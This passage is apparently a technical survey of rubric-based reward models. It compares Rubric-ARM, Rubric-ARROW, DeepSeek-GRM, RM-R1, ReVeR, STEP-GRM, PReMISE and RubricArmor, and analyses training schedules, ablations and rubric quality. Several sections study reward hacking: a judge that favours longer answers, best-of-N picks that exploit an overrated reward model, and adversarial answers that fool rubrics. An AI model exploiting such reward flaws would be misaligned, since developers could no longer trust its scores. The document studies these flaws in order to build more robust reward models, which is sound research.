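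C2 provides partial evidence about the mismatch between the rubrics a judge sees in training and those it sees in use. When both used rubrics from the same untrained writer, a judge trained on helpful and misleading rubrics scored 3.2 points higher on RM-Bench than one trained without rubrics. Removing the misleading rubrics from the training of both the writer and the judge lowered C2's accuracy from 87.8% to 82.2%, the largest drop among its ablations. This ablation resembles OpenRubrics, where the judge trains only on rubrics that passed a filter. However, it also changed the writer's training, so the change to the judge may not explain the whole drop.

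None of these experiments isolates the harm from imitation. RubricBench shows that prompted models write poor rubrics, but those models weren't trained to imitate example rubrics. CDRRM's writer was trained purely by imitation, and its rubrics still made an untrained judge much more accurate. Imitating good examples can evidently work well, especially when the writer can read the answers.

The Nextcloud example shows that it can be hard to tell whether the writer or the judge caused an error, but this problem isn't specific to separate training. Rubric-ARM's writer, for example, gets no reward when the judge misreads a sound rubric and reaches the wrong verdict. Developers can locate such errors by swapping rubrics or judges, as Zhang and colleagues did, whichever way they trained the models. The complaint about separate training depends on comparing the same writer and judge trained separately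 and jointly, and none of these experiments made that comparison.

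## Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Xu and colleagues propose Rubric-ARM as an alternative to separate training. It starts with a rubric writer and a judge much like those of OpenRubrics, then trains them in turns, each on the other's current output. Both models are copies of Qwen3-8B. The writer receives only the prompt, while the judge receives the prompt, both answers and the rubric.

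### One objective for two models

Let $\pi_r$ be the writer and $\pi_j$ the judge, with weights $\theta_r$ and $\theta_j$. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and label $o^*$, the writer samples a rubric $r$ and the judge samples a verdict $o$. Both models train to maximise the expected share of correct verdicts over the preference data:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,o^*)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_j(\cdot\mid x,y_1,y_2,r)}\big[\mathbb{1}(o=o^*)\big]$$

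Xu and colleagues call the rubric a latent action. It is an action in the reinforcement learning sense because a model produces it and is rewarded for its consequences. It is latent because preference data contain answers and labels but no rubrics. The rubric writer therefore has no target text to copy at this stage, and a rubric is valued by how accurate it makes the judge.

Suppose that, for the lease summary in the previous section, the writer produces only two rubrics. The judge is right 90% of the time with the rubric that includes the word limit and 50% of the time with the one that omits it. If the writer produces each rubric half the time, expected accuracy is 70%. It rises to 80% if the writer produces the better rubric three times out of four, and to 75% if the writer stays the same but the judge becomes perfect with the better rubric.

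If both models were updated at once, the writer would be learning what helps a judge that is itself changing, and the judge would have the same problem with the writer. Rubric-ARM therefore freezes one model while the other learns.

### Taking turns

Training begins with SFT on synthetic rubrics and judgments from the kinds of public datasets that OpenRubrics used. GRPO learns from differences between sampled outputs, so it needs models that can already write a usable rubric and a readable verdict. After SFT, the pair closely resembles Rubric-RM, because each model has been trained separately by imitation.

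The judge then takes the first turn. The frozen writer produces one rubric for each training pair, and the system saves computation by storing that rubric and reusing it throughout the turn. The judge writes seven judgments of each pair. Each judgment earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. It also earns a format reward for explaining how the answers fare on every criterion, giving an overall justification and ending with a decision. If five of the seven verdicts are correct and all seven judgments earn the same format reward, GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of about +0.63 and the wrong ones about −1.58. Xu and colleagues also shuffle the order of the answers so the judge can't earn rewards by favouring a position.

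Next, the judge stays frozen and the writer learns. The writer samples six rubrics for a prompt, and the judge applies each one to the pair of answers, always choosing the most probable next token. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The writer gets no reward for format or brevity.

Comparing rubrics within a group corrects a weakness of the OpenRubrics filter, which keeps a useless rubric whenever the judge would have been right without it. On such an easy pair, all six rubrics get a reward of 1, so their advantages are zero and training reinforces none of them. But the reward applies to the rubric as a whole, so if a rubric with eight criteria succeeds only because of the word limit, all eight receive the same advantage. And because the reward depends on a single verdict, a rubric that barely sways the judge toward the right answer gets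 the same reward as one that makes the judge certain.

Xu and colleagues run three such rounds, each on a separate part of the general-domain OpenRubrics data. In principle, training the two models together addresses most of the suspected faults of separate training. The judge trains on rubrics from its own writer, the writer receives rewards only for criteria that its judge can use, and both models train directly on the preference labels.

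### The comparison with expectation-maximisation

In the February version of their paper, Xu and colleagues describe this alternation as a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. EM alternates between estimating the unobserved variables from the current model (the E-step) and refitting the model to those estimates (the M-step). Here the rubric is the unobserved variable, the writer's turn corresponds to the E-step, and the judge's turn corresponds to the M-step. The ICML 2026 version leaves this comparison out of the main text.

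The analogy is loose because an exact E-step would use the label to compute each rubric's probability, while maximising the reward pushes the writer toward producing the better rubric every time. In the lease example, the two rubrics are equally likely beforehand and give the correct verdict with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. An exact E-step would therefore give the better rubric a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%, and the other 36%. The writer also has to choose a rubric without reading the answers, so it must use the same distribution of rubrics for every pair that shares a prompt.

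In exact EM, no step can lower the likelihood of the data. Rubric-ARM lacks this guarantee because it takes noisy gradient steps on a different objective. Xu and colleagues also use the term "coordinate ascent", which describes the method better because it improves one set of weights while holding the other fixed.

### Why the judge goes first

Xu and colleagues justify the order of the turns with an analysis of gradient noise. A policy-gradient method estimates the direction of improvement from samples. If the estimate has high variance, individual updates often point the wrong way.

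For the writer, they take the estimate to be the reward times the score $u_r(r)$, the direction in weight space that makes rubric $r$ more likely. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is correct with that rubric. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{writer}}) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\|u_r(r)\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r(r)\big)$$

The expectation measures noise from the judge, whose verdict can differ between attempts with the same rubric. The remaining term measures how much the average gradient differs between rubrics. For a judge working with one stored rubric $\bar r$, the corresponding variance is

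$$V_{\text{judge}} = \|u_j\|^2\;p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is short for $p(\bar r)$ and $u_j$ is the judge's score for the correct verdict with that rubric.

In the lease example, suppose each score is a single number, +1 for the rubric with the word limit and −1 for the other. The judge's noise contributes the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17, to the writer's variance. The average gradients for the two rubrics are 0.9 and −0.5, each 0.7 from their mean, so they contribute another 0.49. The writer's total variance is therefore 0.66. A judge whose score is 1 under both rubrics has an average variance of only 0.17.

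Xu and colleagues prove a more general form of this inequality, which holds if the writer's score is large enough relative to the judge's. They call this condition mild because the two models write texts of similar length. They conclude from the theorem that the judge should train first, so that the writer, whose training is noisier, has a stable target.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which compares the gradients of two different models with respect to different sets of weights. The result depends on the relative size of the models' scores. If the judge's score in the example were 2 instead of 1, its variance would be 0.17 × 4 = 0.68, slightly more than the writer's. The theorem excludes this case by assumption. A larger gradient also isn't necessarily less reliable, because multiplying every estimate by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred without changing how often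 the estimate points in the right direction. Both models also train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, which would cancel much of a difference in scale.

The comparison also treats the two models unequally. The writer's variance includes differences between rubrics, while the judge's is calculated separately for each stored rubric and then averaged. Including those differences in the judge's variance raises it from 0.17 to 0.21 in the example. If the judge's score were +1 under one rubric and −1 under the other, its variance would be 0.66, equal to the writer's. Storing rubrics prevents them from changing during a turn, but the judge's training still depends on which rubrics the writer happened to produce.

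Most importantly, the analysis omits the group baseline, the average reward that GRPO subtracts to reduce variance. The expected reward in the example is 0.7. After subtracting it, the average gradient is (0.9 − 0.7) × 1 = 0.2 for the better rubric and (0.5 − 0.7) × (−1) = 0.2 for the other. This removes the 0.49 of variance between rubrics, so the writer's variance falls from 0.66 to 0.17. The baseline would change the judge's variance too, so a fair comparison would have to recalculate both. In this example, though, the writer's excess variance comes entirely from omitting the baseline, which the actual training includes.

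Changing verdicts don't add noise to the writer's actual training either, because the judge always chooses the most probable token and so gives the same verdict each time it applies the same rubric to the same pair. Wrong verdicts can still mislead the writer, but repeated sampling wouldn't reveal them.

A simpler argument for training the judge first is that the writer's reward is only as good as the judge's verdicts, so the writer learns more from a better judge. This is plausible but needs an experiment, and the variance theorem adds little to it. The theorem also does not address whether joint training produces a more accurate reward model than separate training.

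### A clear gain with two possible causes

Xu and colleagues tested the trained pair on the ten sets of preference pairs that Liu and colleagues used for OpenRubrics. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9% when prompted to write the rubrics and judge with them. Rubric-RM, the separately fine-tuned pair, averaged 70.1%, and Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%. A majority vote of five judgments raised Rubric-RM to 73.0% and Rubric-ARM to 76.2%.

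Rubric-ARM beat Rubric-RM by 4.7 points overall and on all ten sets, with gains ranging from 0.5 points on IFBench to 9.6 on FollowBench. With a single judgment, it also beat the 71.3% average of the pair of prompted commercial models that produced the OpenRubrics training data.

The advantage carried over to creative writing, which wasn't part of the training data. On WritingPreferenceBench, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and Rubric-RM 60.3%. Rubric-RM's published average doesn't match its genre scores, which average 58.8% when weighted equally. Rubric-ARM averages 62.7% by the same method, so the true gap may be larger than the published one. The two pairs had identical scores on scripts and role-play, so the gain came from the other six genres.

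None of this shows that joint training caused the improvement. Rubric-RM was trained only with SFT. Rubric-ARM adds reinforcement learning on preference labels after SFT, and it also trains the rubric writer and the judge on each other's latest output. Reinforcement learning might have produced most of the gain without the joint training.

A control could separate these explanations. Starting with the same fine-tuned pair, researchers would use reinforcement learning to train the judge on rubrics from the original writer, and the writer with the original judge, for the same number of steps and on the same data. They would then test the two trained models together. Both would have had reinforcement learning, but neither would have adapted to the other's improvements. A score of 74% would mean that coupling adds less than a point, while 71% would mean that it explains most of the gain.

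Xu and colleagues report no such control in their ablations or appendix. They also don't report the reward model's accuracy after each of the three rounds. Those figures would have provided indirect evidence, because the judge's first turn uses rubrics from a writer that has had only SFT, and the coupling grows stronger in later rounds.

The results of C2, described in the previous section, are a reason to take the uncoupled explanation seriously. However, its gain can't be compared with Rubric-ARM's, because the baseline and the benchmark differ and C2's rubric writer reads the answers.

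### Two ablations and one volatile test set

Xu and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, the writer took the first turn in each round instead of the judge. In the other, the judge received no format reward. The table lists Precise IF, a part of RewardBench 2, separately from the other nine test sets. Precise IF tests whether a judge can identify the answer that obeys an exact instruction.

| Version | Average of all ten (%) | Precise IF (%) | Average of the other nine (%) | All ten, five votes (%) |
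|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 41.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| Writer trained first | 72.4 | 24.4 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| No format reward | 72.6 | 25.6 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 34.4 | 74.1 | 73.0 |

Reversing the order lowered the average by 2.4 points, about 1.75 of which came from a 17.5-point drop on Precise IF. The other nine sets fell by 0.8 points on average, though four of them improved, including the chat part of RewardBench, which rose from 89.4% to 93.2%. Similarly, removing the format reward lowered the average by 2.2 points, about 1.6 of which came from Precise IF.

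Precise IF contains only 160 prompts, so the drop from 41.9% to 24.4% amounts to 28 prompts. That is too large to dismiss as luck in the choice of test prompts, but training with a different random seed might give a different score. With five votes, the reversed version recovered to 39.4% on Precise IF and the version without the format reward to 43.8%. More of the loss therefore seems to come from unstable verdicts, which voting can average out, than from rubrics that consistently favor the wrong response.

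Xu and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge gives the writer a less noisy learning signal. The order ablation is compatible with this, but reversing the order also changes which model trains last. Training normally ends with a writer that has adapted to the final judge, while the reversed schedule ends with a judge that has adapted to the final writer. A single run of each schedule can't show whether the difference in results comes from which model trains first or which trains last.

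Outside Precise IF, both ablated versions still beat Rubric-RM by more than 3.5 points. The main gain therefore doesn't depend on the exact schedule or the format reward. Because both versions combine reinforcement learning with coupling, the ablations don't show how much each contributes to the gain.

### Scoring single answers with pairwise labels

Rubric-ARM's judge compares two answers, but GRPO needs a score for each answer. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a judge that scores answers one at a time. Several of them had worked on Rubric-ARM, and they kept its overall plan of starting with SFT and then alternating between training the judge and training the rubric writer.

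Their judge reads one answer, explains whether it meets each criterion, and marks the criterion true or false. Explicit requirements ("hard rules") have a weight of 3 and general principles a weight of 1. Because each criterion can only be true or false, many answers to the same prompt get the same total. The prompted commercial pair's average accuracy fell from 71.3% when it compared answers to 42.1% when it scored them separately, probably because ties counted as errors.

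To break ties, Jiang and colleagues replace each true-or-false verdict with the difference between the judge's probabilities for the two words:

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}, \qquad s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, d_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In an invented example, the rubric has one hard rule and two principles, and both answers pass all three, so they tie on plain verdicts. Suppose the differences are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40 for answer A and 0.96, 0.50 and 0.30 for answer B. Answer A then scores (3 × 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.40)/5 = 0.848 and answer B scores 0.736. The differences measure how confident the judge is after writing its explanation, not how well an answer meets a criterion. An answer that barely satisfies a clear rule can therefore get a higher value than one that satisfies a vague rule very well.

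Such a judge is harder to train because a preference label doesn't include the correct score for either answer. Jiang and colleagues have the judge evaluate each answer several times. An evaluation of the preferred answer gets a reward of 1 if its score is higher than the rejected answer's average, and an evaluation of the rejected answer gets a reward of 1 if its score is lower than the preferred answer's average. Suppose three evaluations of the preferred answer give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three of the rejected answer give 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so the evaluations that gave 0.4 and 0.7 get no reward, and the other four each get 1.

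Comparing with an average is more reliable than comparing single scores. If the two answers' true scores differ by $\Delta$ and each evaluation has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a correct comparison with $n$ evaluations per answer is

$$J_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta = \sigma$, this probability is 76% for single scores and 82% with six evaluations per answer. It exceeds 50% only if the judge already scores the better answer higher on average. Jiang and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions, that GRPO approaches a point where the gradient is small during one model's turn. The proof treats the other model as frozen, so it doesn't establish that the alternation as a whole converges.

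In the writer's turn, the frozen judge scores both answers with each sampled rubric. A rubric gets a reward of +1 if the preferred answer scores higher and −1 otherwise. If the successful rubrics average at least five criteria, the one with the fewest gets 1.1 instead. The paper's main text describes this bonus as a penalty on long or redundant rubrics, but the rule in the appendix depends only on the number of criteria.

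This small bonus can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of six rubrics fails, the failure outweighs the bonus. The failed rubric gets an advantage of −2.2, the shortest successful one gets +0.6, and the rest get +0.4. But on easy pairs, where all six succeed, the shortest gets +2.2 and the others get −0.4, so the writer learns only to be brief. Removing the bonus lowered average accuracy from 73.1% to 72.3%, so the pressure to be brief seems to help slightly on these benchmarks.

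### Results for Rubric-ARROW

On the same ten test sets as before, Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1%, or 75.6% with five votes. The version trained only with SFT averaged 69.3%. Every set improved, so this gain of 3.8 points doesn't depend on Precise IF, unlike the effects in Rubric-ARM's ablations. Jiang and colleagues report the best average among the open models in their comparison, but they left out Rubric-ARM, which had averaged 74.8%. Scoring answers separately therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. Most of the gap with Rubric-ARM comes from FollowBench and the Focus part of RewardBench 2.

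The experiment with ties is less convincing than its summary, because using probabilities clearly beat breaking ties at random on only one of the two benchmarks. On InfoBench, plain true-or-false scores ranked 312 of 488 pairs correctly and 36 wrongly, and tied on 140. Breaking those ties with coin tosses would raise the number of correct pairs to about 382. Probabilities ranked 408 correctly, so they added real information. On IFBench, plain scores ranked 255 pairs correctly and 74 wrongly, and tied on 115. Coin tosses would raise the number correct to about 312, and probabilities got 315. They resolved 59% of the ties correctly but got 21 pairs wrong that the plain scores had ranked correctly.

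Jiang and colleagues instead used a control that replaced every probability with a random one. This made many correct, untied rankings wrong, so the method looked better than it would have against a control that only broke ties at random.

In another test, each reward model picked the best of $N$ candidate answers for each of 100 WildBench prompts, and a frontier model scored the picks against the benchmark's own rubric. The picks made by Rubric-RM and the scalar reward model Skywork began to get worse beyond eight candidates, while Rubric-ARROW's stayed close to the best available. A larger pool gives a reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates, and the same problem arises as a policy trains.

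Jiang and colleagues did not test the alternation itself. Their comparison with the SFT version has the same confound as Rubric-ARM's comparison with Rubric-RM, because it adds reinforcement learning and coupling together. RIFL, another trained rubric method they compared, is somewhat closer to a control. They group it with methods supervised by a frontier model acting as judge. RIFL averaged 71.7%, 1.4 points below Rubric-ARROW, and the gap grew to 3.1 points with five votes. Neither gap isolates the effect of coupling, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

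Jiang and colleagues' main example against RIFL also shows how hard it is to tell whether the rubric or the judge is at fault. The prompt asks for the difference between birding and bird watching. Answer A explains that birding is more active and committed. Answer B absurdly claims that people do birding with their eyes and bird watching with their ears. B wins because it meets four of RIFL's eight criteria and A meets two. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to superficial criteria such as concision and neutral tone. But the judge decided that A, a single plain sentence, was not concise, neutral or clearly organised. If it had credited A with those three qualities, A would have won five to four under the same rubric.

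### One model that writes and judges

Developers can also avoid coordinating two models by having one model write the criteria and apply them in the same output. A single reward for the final verdict then trains both skills. The model always judges with criteria it has just written, so its rubrics come from the same writer in training and in use. This approach is older than Rubric-ARM, and two well-known examples appeared in spring 2025.

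*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM. Given a prompt and one or more answers, the model writes principles, critiques each answer against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. Its developers first found that untrained models gained little from their own principles but did better when those principles were filtered. This suggested that models could write useful criteria, but not reliably.

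Training has two stages. In the first, the model samples several outputs for each example, and the developers discard outputs whose scores contradict the preference label. They also discard examples that the model always gets right, since it has little left to learn from them. The model then learns to imitate the remaining outputs. In the second stage, it trains by GRPO. The reward is +1 if the preferred answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, and the principles get no separate reward.

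DeepSeek-GRM deals with coarse scores by sampling several outputs, each with its own principles, and adding up their scores. If three outputs give answer A 7, 8 and 6 and answer B 7, 6 and 7, the totals are 21 and 20, even though the first output tied them. A second, smaller reward model can filter out poor outputs before the scores are added. This takes more compute than Rubric-ARROW's method of reading probabilities from one judgment, but it evaluates the answers against several sets of principles.

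*RM-R1* (2025) applies the same idea to pairwise comparison. The model first classifies the prompt as a reasoning problem or a chat request. For a reasoning problem, it solves the problem itself and checks the answers against its solution. For a chat request, it writes weighted criteria and justifies them, then compares the answers. The standard version first learns to imitate the reasoning of stronger models, then trains by reinforcement learning on whether its verdicts are correct. Another version starts from models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and uses only reinforcement learning.

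Xu and colleagues included RM-R1 in their benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on the ten test sets, the time to process 100 samples, and the average spread in accuracy across three orderings of the answers on six of those sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Spread from answer order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 | 61.7 | 260 | 4.6 |
| RM-R1-7B, from DeepSeek-distilled model | 59.4 | 171 | 6.2 |
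| RM-R1-14B, from DeepSeek-distilled model | 71.7 | 382 | not reported |
| RM-R1-32B, from DeepSeek-distilled model | 74.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Rubric-RM, two 8B models | 70.1 | 105 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM, two 8B models | 74.8 | 34 | 1.3 |

Rubric-ARM slightly outperformed a single model with 32 billion parameters and ran much faster than the smaller versions of RM-R1, which write long chains of reasoning. It was also the least sensitive to answer order, although this measure can miss errors because a judge could reverse many verdicts when the answers swap places and still get the same number right.

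These results don't show that two models are better than one, because Rubric-ARM also starts from the newer Qwen3 and trains on different data. The base model and data can matter more than the training method: Rubric-RM, trained without reinforcement learning, beat the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models, which were trained with it, by more than 8 points. RM-R1's larger versions also did better than Rubric-ARM on HelpSteer3 and the chat part of RM-Bench. To isolate the effect of splitting the work, a developer would have to train one Qwen3-8B model to write the rubric and judge in a single output, using the same preference pairs as Rubric-ARM.

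The two designs differ in how precisely they can reward good criteria. When Rubric-ARM compares six rubrics, it uses the same frozen judge for all of them, so any difference in reward comes from the rubrics. RM-R1 samples several complete outputs, which vary in both the criteria and the reasoning that follows. An output with poor criteria can reach the correct verdict by chance and earn the reward, and training then reinforces the criteria along with the verdict. Sampling several judgments for each set of criteria would reduce this problem but take more compute.

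They also differ in whether the criteria can depend on the answers. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 read the answers before writing criteria, so they share the strengths and weaknesses of CDRRM's writer. Rubric-ARM's writer needs only the prompt, so its rubrics are reusable, like those of OpenRubrics.

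## Whether learned rubrics state real standards or only predict labels

Rubric-ARM rewards its rubric writer when the judge picks the answer labelled as preferred. The writer can therefore be rewarded for a criterion that helps the judge predict the label but doesn't describe anything that makes an answer good.

Suppose the training data contain many pairs of answers about removing stains from clothes. In each pair, only one answer has headings, and it wins 70% of the time because careful authors also tended to format their answers. A rubric with the single criterion "Uses headings" earns the full reward on those 70% of pairs. Another rubric has the single criterion "Doesn't damage the fabric". Only 30% of pairs contain a harmful method, and the judge gets all of those right. In the other 70%, both answers pass, so the judge has to guess and gets half of them right, for an overall accuracy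 of 30% + 35% = 65%. Training would favour the criterion about headings, even though headings don't help anyone remove a stain.

Under joint training, the judge's interpretation of a phrase can also change. The judge might learn that "maintains a professional tone" tends to appear in rubrics for prompts where the longer answer won, and start picking the longer answer whenever the phrase appears. Training would then reward the writer for using the phrase on such prompts. A person reading the rubric would think tone had decided the verdict.

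### Better prediction and worse agreement with experts

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* tests this directly by measuring both prediction and agreement with expert rubrics for its method, ReVeR. It evaluates ReVeR's rubric writer after SFT and again after reinforcement learning with its frozen judge. For agreement, it compares the writer's criteria with the human rubrics in RubricBench on 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts. The F1 score combines the share of generated criteria that match a human one with the share of human criteria that the generated rubric covers.

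| Measure | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of eleven test sets | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Preference accuracy, RubricBench chat | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Preference accuracy, RubricBench instruction following | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| F1 with expert rubrics, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| F1 with expert rubrics, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |

Prediction improved slightly, but agreement with the experts fell. The 1-point gain in average accuracy could be chance, since the developers trained each model only once. The drop of 5 to 8 points in F1 is harder to attribute to chance, because precision and recall both fell on both sets of prompts.

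The way ReVeR scores answers probably explains much of this. An answer either meets a hard rule or doesn't, while each principle gets a score from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and its scores on the principles average $\bar p$, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so principles matter only when two answers meet the same number of hard rules. If both answers meet three hard rules and the rubric has no principles, they tie and the writer gets no reward. If the rubric also asks for good organisation and the judge gives the preferred answer 80 and the other 60, the totals are 3.79 and 3.59, and the writer gets the full reward. A principle scored at random would still earn the reward about half the time, so training favours adding a principle that breaks ties, whatever it measures.

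The share of hard rules in the rubrics fell accordingly, from 48% to 38% on chat and from 66% to 53% on instruction following. The writer stopped covering some expert criteria, including requirements to answer entirely in Spanish and to use limerick form, and used words such as "accurately" and "organized" more often. On instruction following, ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4% of pairs. The benchmark counts ties as errors, so deciding those 2.7% of pairs by coin toss would have raised accuracy by about 1.35 points, more than the actual gain of 1.1.

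Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this drawback. In the same comparison, Rubric-ARM's writer had slightly higher F1 scores than Rubric-RM's, which was trained only with SFT (23.6 versus 22.8 on chat, and 34.9 versus 32.2 on instruction following). Rubric-ARM's judge has to pick one of two answers, so its writer gains less from criteria that only break ties. However, Rubric-ARM's rubrics covered fewer of the experts' criteria than Rubric-RM's did, and scored higher only because a larger share of their own criteria matched the experts'.

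Some of ReVeR's loss may also come from how the rubrics were matched. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted specific practical details. The rubric from the model trained by reinforcement learning required "actionable steps" such as posture and swallowing rhythm, but the model that compared the rubrics didn't count this as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a test that depends less on wording. The test edits an answer to change whether it meets one expert criterion, then checks whether the result on any criterion in the generated rubric also changes. The fall in ReVeR's share of hard rules doesn't depend on the matching, so at least that part of the change is real.

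### Checking the steps before the verdict

A model can also write sensible criteria and then misapply them to reach a verdict it was already likely to give. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a single model that reads two answers, writes criteria, decides which answer is better on each one, and gives a final verdict. Training compares only the final verdict with the preference label. A model could therefore pick the longer answer, declare it better on every criterion, and receive the full reward whenever the longer answer is the one labelled as preferred.

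Their method, STEP-GRM, adds a training signal for each of the earlier steps. To improve the criteria, it uses a reference rubric that the model doesn't receive when it writes its evaluation. It then recalculates each token's probability with the reference rubric in the prompt. If $\Delta_t$ is the resulting change in the log-probability of token $t$, that token gets the weight $\sigma(5\Delta_t)$ in an additional training loss. A token that becomes about 1.5 times as probable gets a weight of 0.88, and one that becomes two-thirds as probable gets 0.12. Training therefore mainly reinforces the parts of the evaluation that the reference rubric supports.

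To improve the verdicts on single criteria, Chen and colleagues train a separate model, the probe, and then freeze it. The probe receives the prompt, both answers and one criterion, and judges whether A is better, B is better, or they tie. It isn't given the rest of the evaluation, so it can't copy the final verdict. The main model earns a reward equal to the share of its single-criterion verdicts that match the probe's. If it picks A on all five criteria and the probe picks A on two, B on one and a tie on two, this reward is 0.4. Freezing the probe prevents the two models from developing a shared code.

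Chen and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer3, where human annotators had explained their preferences. A language model turned those explanations into reference evaluations and compared the method's outputs with them.

| Training | Final verdict correct (%) | Criteria consistent with human feedback (%) | Verdicts on matched criteria correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
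| SFT, then reward for the final verdict only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding only the final verdict made the verdict more accurate but made both the criteria and their application worse. The two additions, reference rubrics and a probe, mostly had their intended effects. Removing the reference rubrics lowered the score for the criteria by 6.5 points and the score for their application by 2.4, while removing the probe lowered those scores by 2.8 and 9.3 points, respectively.

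This difference barely shows on ordinary benchmarks. With a 4-billion-parameter model, STEP-GRM averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3% for training on the final verdict alone. Replacing the probe with a model of the same size that hadn't been trained for the task gave an average of 78.5%, no better than using no probe. The probe learned from another language model's evaluations, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a verdict is right, and the comparison with human feedback is stronger evidence.

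### Four tests for a rubric derived from preferences

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, looked at reusable rubrics, whose criteria apply to many prompts, and audited them along four axes:

- Structural adequacy is about the wording. Each criterion should measure one thing, have a clear scope, and be possible to check from the answer.
- Reliability is the stability of the scores across different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criteria.
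- Preference fit covers how often the criteria apply, how many independent qualities they measure, and how accurately a judge using them predicts preferences.
- Adversarial robustness is resistance to answers that score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The fool rate is the share of attempts that succeed, according to a verifier that doesn't know the score.

The audit covered rubrics from PReMISE's discovery method and five earlier methods: Auto-Rubric, Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and AgentEval. AgentEval derives rubrics from task descriptions, and the others derive them from preference pairs. In the table, agreement is 1 if judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

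| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges | Criteria that apply to an average prompt (%) | Fool rate (%) | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 63 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 3 | 29.7 | 68.7 |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 40 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 75 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 82 | 33.0 | 68.2 |
| PReMISE, as discovered | 0.53 | 58 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
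| PReMISE, selected for preference fit | 0.50 | 34 | 43.2 | 68.6 |
| PReMISE, reworded for robustness | 0.52 | 58 | 36.0 | 64.9 |

No source was best on all four axes. The five earlier methods were within 1.2 points of each other in preference accuracy, but their fool rates ranged from 30% to 52%. Agreement between judges didn't guarantee robustness. Inverse CAI and AgentEval had nearly the same agreement, but Inverse CAI's criteria were much easier to exploit.

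Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy even though only 3% of its criteria applied to an average prompt. Roy and colleagues measured applicability on only one of their four datasets, but a rubric that rarely applies can't account for much of that accuracy. The judges probably predicted most of the labels from their own judgment of quality.

The last two rows of the table show repairs to PReMISE's rubrics. The discovery method favours criteria on which paired answers often differ, such as length, even though the longer answer may win only half the time. Keeping only criteria that usually favour the preferred answer raised accuracy by 3.6 points. This removes length when it doesn't predict the label, but would keep it in a dataset where annotators liked long answers. The other repair rewrites criteria that reward bad answers, for example by capping the score when a particular fault is present.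 It lowered the fool rate by about 10 points but left accuracy almost unchanged, so testing accuracy alone would not have shown its benefit. The fool rates are approximate, because a majority of human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifier flagged in a calibration test.

### Revising rubrics against bad answers that pass

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test to write rubrics for individual prompts. Its system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric from a prompted language model and looks for an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, which an independent judge must confirm. The system then revises the rubric until the answer fails at least one criterion, and repeats the process for up to seven rounds. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia.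 The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

GPT-4.1-mini marked each criterion as met or unmet. The revised rubrics averaged 77.1% on nine sets of preference pairs, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for those from the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on JudgeBench), so the improvement came mainly from better criteria. When the system described possible defects without writing an answer, the average was only 71.7%, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric is evidently much less useful than having it produce a bad answer that passes.

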